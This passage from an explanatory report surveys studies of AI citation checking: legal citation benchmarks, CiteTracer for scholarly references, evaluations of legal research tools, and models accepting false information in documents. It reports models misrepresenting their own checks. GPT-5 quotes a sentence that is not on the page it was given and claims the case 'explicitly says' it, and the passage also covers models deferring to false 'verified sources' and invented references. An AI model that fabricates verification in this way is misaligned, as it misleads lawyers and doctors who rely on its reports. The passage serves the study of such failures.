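| Name | *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* | *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* |
| Volume and reporter | 995 F.2d | 995 F.2d |
| First page | 348 | 346 |
| Court | Second Circuit | Second Circuit |
| Year | 1993 | 1993 |

The court, year and volume fit, so the citation would pass a quick check. But *Malcolm* is about whether a judge could try 48 asbestos claims together, which has nothing to do with grand juries.

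The next step is to search for the name. Justia's free list, *1993 Second Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law*, includes *In re Grand Jury Subpoena Duces Tecum Dated October 29, 1992*, at 1 F.3d 87. That may be the intended case, but someone would have to read it before citing it in a brief. The same list has no entry for *Malcolm* under 25 May 1993, the day it was decided, but the case is certainly real. A later asbestos ruling on the New York Courts website cites it at 995 F.2d 346.

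The checker should record this citation as mismatched and note what the number leads to. The mismatch alone doesn't show that the citation was fabricated, because people also make citation errors. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested found 17 such errors in briefs filed before 2022, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and 216 F.3d 659 for 276 F.3d 659. In errors like these, nearly all the other details match the real case, and the right citation is easy to find.

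### A test with planted errors

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short excerpts, to measure how well AI systems do this work. A thousand came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were statements by language models about what a case had decided. The researchers checked these against Westlaw and found that 42 were correct. They used 390 of the 1,300 excerpts for the test.

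Five models worked as *agents*, using tools over a series of steps. They could look up a citation, search CourtListener or the web, open a decision and search its text. Each agent had 30 steps per excerpt, and after each step it updated a list marking every citation, quotation and holding as correct, hallucinated or pending. The same models also judged the excerpts without tools. Separately, the researchers tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Opus 4.8 and access to CourtListener.

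| System | Recall with search | Precision with search | Recall without | Precision without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 43.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 31.5% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.7% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 35.1% | 14.6% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | – | – |

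For every 100 errors planted in LePhantomCite, GPT-5 with search found about 84 and raised roughly 120 false alarms, while Claude Code found about 63 and raised about 20. A lawyer checking one brief before filing it would probably prefer GPT-5's longer list, since looking up a good citation takes minutes and missing a bad one can lead to sanctions. A court clerk screening many briefs might not have time to check that list. In real briefs an even larger share of the flags would be false, because fewer citations would be wrong than in LePhantomCite, where about a quarter contained a planted error.

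Search helped all five models find more errors, but it lowered precision for three of them. An agent that searches for a genuine case and can't find it may wrongly flag a citation it would otherwise have accepted.

Recall also depended heavily on the type of error.

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 58.1% |
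| Mismatched name | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 49.1% |
| Wrong pinpoint page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

The perfect scores for non-existent cases are less impressive than they look, because the researchers made sure the planted citations were false by using reporters that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter. Citations to invented cases such as *Varghese* usually have a real reporter and a believable volume. The mismatched names are a more realistic test, and GPT-5 and Gemini caught all of those too.

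No system was reliable on page numbers. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so the agents often had nothing to check against.

### Why the agents missed errors

The published percentages imply that the test excerpts contained 314 planted errors and that GPT-5 missed 49. In 37% of the misses, it ran out of steps. In another 31%, it stopped before checking everything, overlooked part of a citation or ignored the required format.

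GPT-5 wasted many steps on repeated searches. It looked up the same citation more than once in 40% of the excerpts and repeated an identical search within a decision in 26%. This mostly happened after a search failed, when it tried the same query again instead of concluding that the material was false. In 8% of excerpts, it found a passage and then searched for it again in slightly different words. When the second search failed, it sometimes became less confident in a quotation it had already confirmed.

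Only 7.4% of Claude Code's calls were repeats, but 21.5% of its calls to CourtListener were invalid because it guessed tool names instead of looking them up. Ordinary software could prevent much of this by blocking repeated searches and requiring a verdict on every citation before the task ends.

Full briefs would be even harder for these agents to check. The typical excerpt contained two citations and none contained more than 17, whereas the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 in 193 pages. At CourtListener's limit of 60 citations a minute, the lookups alone for that brief would take about 17 minutes.

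Newer models have replaced the ones in this experiment and probably waste fewer steps, but they still can't find a decision that isn't in the database.

### Real cases that free databases lack

The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that the researchers had not altered but that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, Qwen3.6-27B 62.1%, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%.

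GPT-5 did better than Gemini because it often searched beyond CourtListener. It confirmed 40 of the citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. One of those it confirmed was *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442 ("WL" marks a Westlaw number). CourtListener returned nothing, but a web search found a federal court document that cited the case. This is good evidence that the case exists if the document is older than ChatGPT. A recent filing is much weaker evidence, since its author may have copied a fabricated citation.

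Claude Code searched for the decision itself instead of its number. This avoids many false alarms, because CourtListener may have a case without listing its Westlaw number. But it also leaves the number unchecked, which may be one reason Claude Code missed some of the mismatched names.

Missing records are common. CourtListener's lookup could not find 2,854, or about 10%, of the 27,949 different citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. Most of those had only a number from Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. Suppose that a model invents 1.23% of its citations, the rate for the best GPT-4o release, and that every invention comes back as "not found". A thousand citations would then include about 12 inventions and about 100 genuine cases that the database lacks, so only one in nine "not found" results would be an invented case. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, it would be about two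 in five, so a missing record is stronger evidence of invention when the model that wrote the brief invents citations more often.

American court decisions are in the public domain, but no single free service holds them all. PACER, the federal courts' system, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. People who represent themselves, the largest group in Charlotin's database, are the least likely to have a subscription.

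The check is much easier in Canada, where law societies fund CanLII, a free database with decisions from all Canadian courts and generally complete coverage after 2001. Liu and colleagues quote an Ontario tribunal as saying that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". A failed search for a recent Canadian decision is therefore strong evidence that the decision was invented. An American court can't fairly draw the same conclusion from a failed search on CourtListener. Wider free access to American decisions would probably improve checking as much as a better model would.

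### References in scholarly papers

Scholars and doctors can follow the same six steps with titles, authors, journals and DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built a program called CiteTracer that does this automatically. It sorts references into three classes:

- "Real" references match a publication, apart from harmless differences such as initials, abbreviated journal names or "et al."
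- "Hallucinated" references contradict the records in at least one detail, such as the title, authors, journal, year or identifier, or have no record at all.
- "Potential" references need a person to look at them. The author may appear under a nickname, the source may be a blog post, or the reference may give a volume number that no database records.

The label "hallucinated" also covers citations that give the wrong year for a real paper. Li and colleagues warn against treating such errors as evidence of misconduct.

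CiteTracer first looks for a reference in its own store of known publications, then follows any link or DOI in the reference. If it needs more evidence, it queries eight scholarly databases at once, including PubMed for medicine, and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as it has enough evidence to call the reference real, so it can label a reference "hallucinated" only after all the available searches have failed to confirm it. The program decides about 62% of references using simple rules, without a language model, and checks roughly one reference every two seconds.

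A person can check by hand in the same order, starting with the DOI, then PubMed or another index, then the web. A working DOI doesn't prove that the cited paper exists, because an invented reference can contain the DOI of a different paper.

Li and colleagues compared CiteTracer with three chatbots on 2,450 references made from real ones, many of them deliberately altered. The table shows how often each system labeled a reference as hallucinated.

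| System | Real references | References with a planted error | "Potential" references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 3.3% | 99.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.9% | 96.7% | 64.2% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 2.3% | 86.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 46.3% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as CiteTracer at catching errors, but it rejected most of the references that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted. Writing "Kate" for "Katherine", for instance, is not enough reason to reject a reference. However, CiteTracer had an advantage because the researchers built both the program and the test around the same categories.

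Those figures are for references in BibTeX, a format that labels each part of a reference. When CiteTracer read references from a PDF, it wrongly flagged 6.8% of the real ones as hallucinated, about twice the rate for BibTeX. At that rate, a paper with 40 real references would get nearly three false flags. A good first check on any flag is to compare the program's copy of the reference with the original page.

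The researchers also ran CiteTracer on 957 references that conference organisers had already identified as fabricated. Of these, 807 came from 647 papers rejected without review by ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and 150 came from 41 papers rejected by a conference that the study doesn't name. CiteTracer classified 929 (97.1%) as hallucinated and the other 28 as "potential". None of the 957 was genuine, so a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100%. The test also included only fabrications that the organisers had caught, and they may have missed more convincing ones.

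The method seems to work in medicine too. Without any adjustment, CiteTracer correctly classified 97.5% of 1,000 biomedical references, again with planted changes.

### How common invented references are

The 647 rejected ICLR papers were not published, but Yin's audit shows that many other papers with invented references are. Li and colleagues cite two counts from leading AI conferences, where authors use language models heavily. Sakai and colleagues counted about 300 papers with hallucinated references at computational linguistics conferences, and GPTZero, which sells detection software, reported 100 new hallucinations in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025.

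GPTZero's count depends on how carefully people checked the references its software flagged. In the CiteTracer test, the software wrongly flagged 37% of the real references in PDFs as hallucinated. Yin's figure of at least 146,932 invented references for 2025 is a better guide to the scale of the problem.

An invented reference in a published paper also makes later checks harder, because someone who searches the web for it may find it in a respectable reference list. Confirmation that the source exists should therefore come from the article itself or an index entry for it, never just from another paper that cites it.

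### Lookup tools for lawyers and courts

Free Law Project launched the CourtListener service in April 2024 for organisations that generate citations or look them up (*Citation Lookup API*, 2024). People can still look up one citation at a time on an older page. In May 2026 Free Law Project connected the database to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. O'Diah's *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (2026) says that users can ask Claude to verify citations and that other AI agents can also connect to the database. According to Anthropic's *CourtListener* page, the connection can extract citations and check them against the database.

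The Claude Code experiment is close to an independent test of this arrangement, because its agent also reached CourtListener through a connector. The agent missed about one in six mismatched names and nearly all the wrong pages. A lawyer who uses the connector should ask Claude to list the name, court and year it found for each citation, so that mismatches are easy to see.

Other tools are newer or cost money. cite.review's *FAQ* describes a free checker whose code anyone can inspect. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announced another tool for lawyers in October. Among commercial products, Clearbrief's checker works inside Microsoft Word and flags missing cases and sources, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reported that Filevine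 released a hallucination checker in September 2026. These descriptions come largely from the makers, and independent tests are scarce.

LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a journalist's test of the product on a brief containing both real and made-up citations. The checker caught the made-up ones, but it also marked several real ones as invalid. It reported cases that had only a Westlaw number as "not found" in CourtListener, the same message it gave for the made-up citations. It rejected other real cases, such as *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*, because the brief had abbreviated their names, as lawyers normally do.

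## Checking that a source supports the claim

A citation can match a real source in every detail and still misrepresent its contents. One court filing in Charlotin's database cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309, for the statement that a lawyer's "duty to supervise is nondelegable". *Zubulake* is a real 2003 decision, and the filing gives its name, volume, page, court and year correctly, but the quoted words do not appear in it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) uses this filing as an example of misrepresentation.

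Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source's text. A keyword search is little help, because a passage that supports a claim shares most of its vocabulary with passages that merely deal with the same subject. Even a sentence that matches a legal claim word for word may not be the law, for example if it comes from a dissenting judge. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority justifies it for the jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding in question.

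### The procedure

1. Isolate the claim. Write down the one statement that the citation has to support, with all its limits ("in people over 75", "under New York law"). If the sentence makes two claims, check each separately.
2. Open the cited page itself, not a summary of it. Read far enough around the passage to see whose view it gives. In a court decision it may be the majority, a dissent or one side's argument, and in a scientific paper it may be a result or only a hypothesis.
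3. Decide whether the passage states the claim, implies it, contradicts it or merely discusses the subject.
4. Copy out the words that decide the matter. If there are none, mark the claim as unsupported.

Suppose a report cites a trial for the claim that a drug reduces deaths in people over 75. These invented passages show the four possible verdicts.

| Passage on the cited page | Verdict |
|---|---|
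| "Among participants over 75, fewer died on the drug than on placebo." | States the claim |
| "Deaths fell in every age group" (the trial included people over 75) | Implies it |
| "We found no difference in deaths among participants over 75." | Contradicts it |
| "Doctors often prescribe the drug to people over 75, whose risk of death is high." | Merely discusses the subject |

The last passage is the most dangerous for a hurried reader, because it contains every important word of the claim.

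Lawyers sometimes cite cases for reasons other than supporting a claim, such as to record what happened earlier in a lawsuit or to point out a contrary decision with the words "but see". About 70% of the case citations in Verma's material directly supported a legal claim, and the experiment used only those.

### Three grades of planted error

Verma took 2,064 such citations from US court opinions and 442 from legal briefs, and made some of them wrong in one of three ways:

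- An easy error replaces the cited case with one from an unrelated document.
- A medium error replaces it with another case cited earlier in the same opinion. The briefs lacked the earlier paragraphs, so they have no errors of this grade.
- A hard error keeps the right case and changes only the page number.

The model received the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation named no page. It answered yes or no to whether the source supported the claim, and gave a reason. The model didn't have to search for anything, so any wrong answer came from misreading the text.

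Verma tested thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in fourteen configurations, with one model run at two reasoning settings. They caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors and 74% to 93% of the medium ones, but they caught fewer citations to the wrong page: 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table shows seven of the fourteen configurations.

| Model | Medium errors caught, opinions | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Good citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Good citations flagged, briefs |
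|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

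Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most wrong pages in court opinions. GPT-4o caught the most there but rejected one good citation in three. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught almost as many wrong pages as GPT-4o with a third of the false alarms, so many of GPT-4o's false alarms did little to help it catch errors. The trade-off Verma describes between recall and false alarms therefore explains only part of the difference between the models.

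Longer reasoning improved GPT-5.4's results. With high reasoning effort, it caught 11 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions and 18 points more in briefs, and its false alarms fell slightly. It still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions.

Every model did better on briefs than on opinions. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, so a wrong page stands out more, but didn't test this.

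### How a wrong page fools a model

One of the opinions deals with the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a rule of securities law under which clear warnings in a prospectus can keep an optimistic forecast from being misleading. The opinion cites page 364 of *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, 7 F.3d 357, for the point that the doctrine reflects the "unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371.

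The claim to check is that courts must read statements in context. Page 371 describes a section of the Taj Mahal casino's prospectus that warned investors that competition in Atlantic City was intense. The page comes from the right case and contains an example of the warnings that the doctrine is about, but it has no sentence about reading statements in context, so the verdict is "merely discusses the subject".

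GPT-5 accepted the citation. It wrote that the case "explicitly says" that a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation in context, and it put a full sentence to that effect in quotation marks, but the sentence isn't on page 371. GPT-5 gave this kind of false assurance for roughly two thirds of the wrong page numbers it missed, and a lawyer reading the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

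Some of the quotations may come from the model's memory. Given the wrong page of *SEC v. Chenery*, GPT-5 reported finding the phrase "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement" there. The phrase is in the Supreme Court's opinion, but on a different page. Because the case is famous, GPT-5 had probably learned the phrase in training and attributed it to the page it was given. If so, models may be most prone to this error with landmark cases.

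An ordinary text search would catch many of these errors, provided it allows for brackets, omissions and scanning mistakes. Most of the hard examples contain a supposedly word-for-word quotation from the source, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quotation wasn't on the cited page. A person can also search the page for any quotations in the model's explanation and reject those that don't appear there.

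### Asking for support on the page

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, instructing the model to confirm that any quoted words appear in the text, to judge the specific page rather than the case in general, and never to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless the words are there. The prompt included an example of a wrong page from the right case.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Good citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Good citations flagged, briefs |
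|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 54.0% → 77.3% | 5.4% → 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% | 82.0% → 89.0% | 14.4% → 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% | 82.7% → 89.2% | 11.9% → 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 74.8% → 91.0% | 12.0% → 36.7% |

All fourteen configurations caught more wrong pages, but they also flagged more good citations. Verma concludes that the prompt makes models more skeptical in general without making them more selective. That is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms tripled, but it seems too harsh overall. In court opinions, recall rose by more percentage points than the false positive rate in 13 of the 14 configurations. In briefs, Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose by 23 points and its false positive rate by less than two. These gains justify adding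 a few sentences to a prompt.

GPT-5's recall rose by 14.1 points on errors that involved a quotation and by 10.5 points on those that didn't, so the gain didn't come only from matching quotations.

### How reliable the Verma results are

The experiment counts every citation with a changed page number as wrong, but some may still be correct, because a court can repeat a point a few pages later. A model that accepts one of these is scored as missing an error, so the true recall may be somewhat higher.

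Three legal analysts checked a small sample of the labels. Each judged 23 citations from each set, and only ten per set went to all three. On average they agreed with the expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, though one analyst agreed only 77% and 70% of the time. More importantly, the analysts saw the whole cited decision, while the models saw only the cited page. Someone with the whole decision can easily find support on page 364 and approve a citation to page 371. The check is therefore weak evidence about the labels on the hard errors, which matter most to the conclusions.

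The results for briefs also rest on only the 145 case citations that named a page, so differences of a few points between models could be due to chance.

Citing the wrong page of the right case usually inconveniences readers rather than misleading them, because they will probably find the passage nearby. Verma uses these errors as a controlled test of careful reading and doesn't claim that models make them often. The medium errors are probably closer to what happens when a chatbot cites a relevant case for the wrong point, and the models caught about three quarters or more of them. In a small extra test, Verma replaced the right case with one that the right case had distinguished or criticised. The models caught 68% to 100% of these substitutions, again a higher share than for wrong pages in opinions. Liu and colleagues, whose agents had to find the sources themselves, also recorded their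 lowest recall on wrong pages.

### When the model has the whole decision

Results look much better when the task is to check whether a decision supports a claim anywhere in its text. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built a test called PARCEL from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. Its 3,396 short claims are written like the explanations lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A quarter of the claims are true to the decision, half contradict it, and a quarter add something the decision doesn't contain.

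Seven models read the full decision and sorted the claims into "supported", "refuted" and "not found". Gemini 3 Flash got 97% right, Llama 3.3 70B got 81%, and the other five got at least 90%. Gemini may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to collect the sample claims and apparently to write the test claims.

The models had more trouble detecting additions than contradictions. On average, they accepted 15.4% of the claims that were absent from the decision and 4.3% of those that contradicted it. Llama raised the first figure considerably by accepting almost half of the absent claims. Without Llama, the average is about 10%, still more than twice the rate for contradictions.

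The models did worst on claims that mentioned a relevant precedent the decision never cites, classifying only 72% of them correctly. They also had some trouble telling the majority's view from a dissent (86%). Reversed outcomes, where "affirmed" became "reversed", were easy (96%).

Demir and Canbaz examined 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong, and found that the models often relied on their own legal knowledge instead of the text. One decision mentions a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, and the claim describes the case as one about leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The section does cover that offence, but the decision doesn't describe it, so answering "supported" counts as an error. Many lawyers would agree with the models here. Relying on outside knowledge becomes dangerous when the claim states the law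 correctly but the cited court never said it, because an opponent who reads the decision will find no support for the claim.

The gap between PARCEL and the Verma experiment suggests that a good model with the full text is useful as a first check on whether a case supports a claim at all, but is much less reliable when it approves a page number.

### Real laws cited for the wrong point

Court lookups and reference databases catch sources that don't exist. How much this helps depends on what share of bad citations are invented, which Manrique and colleagues are among the few to have measured. On 350 of the written-answer questions in their Colombian test, the 15 models cited 5,140 laws and other authorities by number. Of these citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were to a real authority that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% were to an authority that doesn't exist.

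A tool that only checks whether a source exists would therefore have caught about 82 of roughly 2,400 bad citations, or 3.4%. Removing those would have raised the share of correct citations from 53% to 54%. A lawyer who saw a green tick beside each remaining citation might well trust them more than before.

GPT-5.4 cited correctly 90.3% of the time, but Nvidia's Nemotron 49B did so only 23.1% of the time. The models had particular trouble with exact references. Four of the ten hardest written questions were about which article of a 2022 law on conciliation contained a certain rule. Readers also couldn't judge whether an answer was correct by how directly it addressed the question. Across 11,055 written answers, the correlation between directness and correctness was only 0.08.

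GPT-5.4 classified the citations, including its own, which could have biased the results. But a legal expert and two students checked a sample without knowing which model had written each answer, and they agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a bad citation. In the other 9%, they found a bad citation where GPT-5.4 had found none, so 45.2% may be too low. The researchers also found that GPT-5.4 was stricter with its own answers than with those of most other models.

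These figures are for models answering from memory, and many of the models were old or small. The best models in the Thai test cited almost no invented sections, but the real sections they cited may still have been irrelevant.

### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval should help most with errors like the Colombian ones. A model given the text of a law doesn't need to remember article numbers, and the user gets a link to a real document. But each step can still fail. The search may return a passage on the right subject that doesn't answer the question, or miss the one that does. The model may then misread the passage, or answer from memory and cite the passage without having used it.

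LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations in 2023. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that kind of promise in the first preregistered study of such products, with methods fixed in advance. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or falsely claimed that a source supported it. The research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

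Westlaw's tool had the 33% rate and Lexis+ AI had the 17% rate. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports one likely reason: Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219. A longer answer makes more claims, and one false claim is enough for the whole answer to count as an error. If errors are spread evenly through the text, the rates are about 11% per 100 words for Westlaw and 8% for Lexis, so length explains much but not all of the difference.

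Both products have changed since then, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the study to current versions. The problem has continued, though. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender complained that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. A question about temporary insanity in Missouri, for instance, might produce a plausible rule and a real case that doesn't contain it. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. Demir cites a case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

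### Newer tests of research tools

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested the Westlaw and Lexis tools that compare the laws of all fifty states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and compared the answers with tables compiled by government lawyers. They also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build.

| Tool | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | Real laws found |
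|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw AI answered yes far too often, and its errors show how retrieval goes wrong. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefit. For Alaska, the tool answered yes and cited provisions on recovering food stamps and on child support. Both are real and closely related, but neither allows the deduction. The tool made 20 errors of this general kind on that question alone.

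Lexis+ AI had the opposite fault and missed most of the laws that existed. When the researchers repeated 24 of the questions for three states at a time, half of the answers changed, and accuracy on those 24 questions rose from 66% to 83%. Anyone using such a tool has good reason to ask about a few states at a time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial products. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information. The government's tables also had gaps. The researchers reviewed STARA's 181 apparent false alarms and found that 135 were real laws the government lawyers had missed, which raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They didn't review the other tools' false alarms in full. In a sample of Westlaw's, about one in ten was correct, which would add only about four points to its 58% accuracy if the rest were similar.

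*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, built from two search methods and four models, on 317 questions about the GDPR, the European data protection law, and a national civil code in French. With keyword search and GPT-5, 20.1% of the answers on the GDPR contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. With the weakest model, Llama 3 8B, the figure reached 48.3%.

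An answer again counted as flawed if it contained even one bad claim. Only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR were bad, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, so 20.1% of them were flawed. That rose to 36.2% when the researchers replaced keyword search with a method that matches meanings.

The best published result, 8.3% for GPT-5 on the civil code, is doubtful. Counting only contradicted claims should give a lower figure, but it gives 16.6% for the same system.

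In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI published a test with more favourable results. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three legal research products and ChatGPT matched or beat the accuracy of human lawyers. The maker of Alexi, one of the products, announced a score of 80%, against 71% for the lawyers. The test used 200 questions on US law, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that it did not include the market leaders.

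These tests differ too much in their questions and scoring to show a trend. The Vals result is a reminder, though, that lawyers working without these tools also make mistakes. Still, at 80% accuracy, one answer in five is wrong, and the user can't tell which one without opening the sources.

### Scientific claims

Models have had similar trouble with scientific papers. Verma cites a 2024 experiment by Press and colleagues, who gave models an excerpt from a paper and asked which paper it was citing. The models were right 4% to 19% of the time, compared with 70% for people. The models' most common mistake was to choose a paper on a similar topic, much as GPT-5 accepted a page about casinos from the right case. Identifying a cited paper is harder than judging a source already supplied, so the low scores don't apply when a doctor gives a model the full text of a trial.

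In later work on the same task, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that models identified the right paper more often when they had more of the text around the claim and could search inside the candidate papers. A doctor who asks a model to check a reference can similarly give it the whole paragraph containing the claim and the full article, since an abstract often leaves out the patients, doses and outcomes that the claim depends on.

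## Recognising false information in documents given to the model

Comparing a claim with its source works only if the source is genuine. Suppose Steven Schwartz had given a model the invented *Varghese* opinion and asked whether it supported his argument that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. The correct answer would have been yes, because the opinion discussed that point. Professionals often give models documents that someone else wrote, such as an opponent's brief, a client's emails or a discharge note from another hospital. If one of these contains a falsehood, the model may well repeat it as fact.

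### Why models accept what they are given

Most people who paste a document into a chatbot want it to work with the contents, not dispute them, and companies train chatbots to be helpful in that way. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used simple questions about drug safety. Danielle Bitterman, who worked on the study, said in Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* that general-purpose models "tend to prioritize helpfulness over critical thinking".

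Users often need the model to stick to the document. Demir and Canbaz counted relying on outside legal knowledge as an error in their test. But someone screening a doubtful document needs the model to use outside knowledge, and has to ask it to do so.

Professional wording also makes a falsehood more convincing. In the text that models learn from, statements in the style of a discharge summary or a court opinion are probably true more often than statements in a forum post. The style is therefore some evidence that a statement is reliable, but anyone can imitate it.

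In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then asked them again with a short note saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right. Ignorance can't explain the change, because the models had just answered these questions correctly. When the note's wording was varied in the five open models, a hedged note overturned the fewest answers and a "verified" one the most.

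In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. To look for the cause, Kumar and Chopra measured how each kind of endorsement shifted the models' activations on average, then cancelled that shift as the model answered. In three open models, cancelling the "source" shift lowered agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while cancelling the "user" shift lowered it by at most 11. A company could therefore train a chatbot to stop agreeing with its users and still leave it prone to accepting false information in documents.

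This is not yet a remedy, because Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the altered models still used correct sources well. Customers of a commercial chatbot also can't change its activations.

### Invented details in patient cases

Medicine has the most direct tests. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis...*, wrote 300 patient cases, which doctors checked. Each case contained one invented detail: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. Six models responded to the cases under three conditions, which produced 5,400 answers:

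- normal settings
- a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations
- a temperature of 0, a setting that removes the randomness from the model's choice of words

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what the non-existent test measures. They report hallucination rates of 50% to 82% across the six models. That range can't cover every condition, because the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23% with the cautionary prompt.

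The caution was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. It lowered the average error rate by a third, from 66% to 44%, though one of the researchers described this as cutting the errors "nearly in half". Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because it makes answers more repeatable, not more accurate.

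A hospital could easily add the one-line warning to every prompt. However, all 300 cases contained an invented detail, so the study can't show how often a warned model would flag genuine tests as doubtful. Newer models may not do better by default. Respan, a software vendor, says a 2026 follow-up using the same method found a rate of 65% for GPT-5.

### Discharge notes and forum posts

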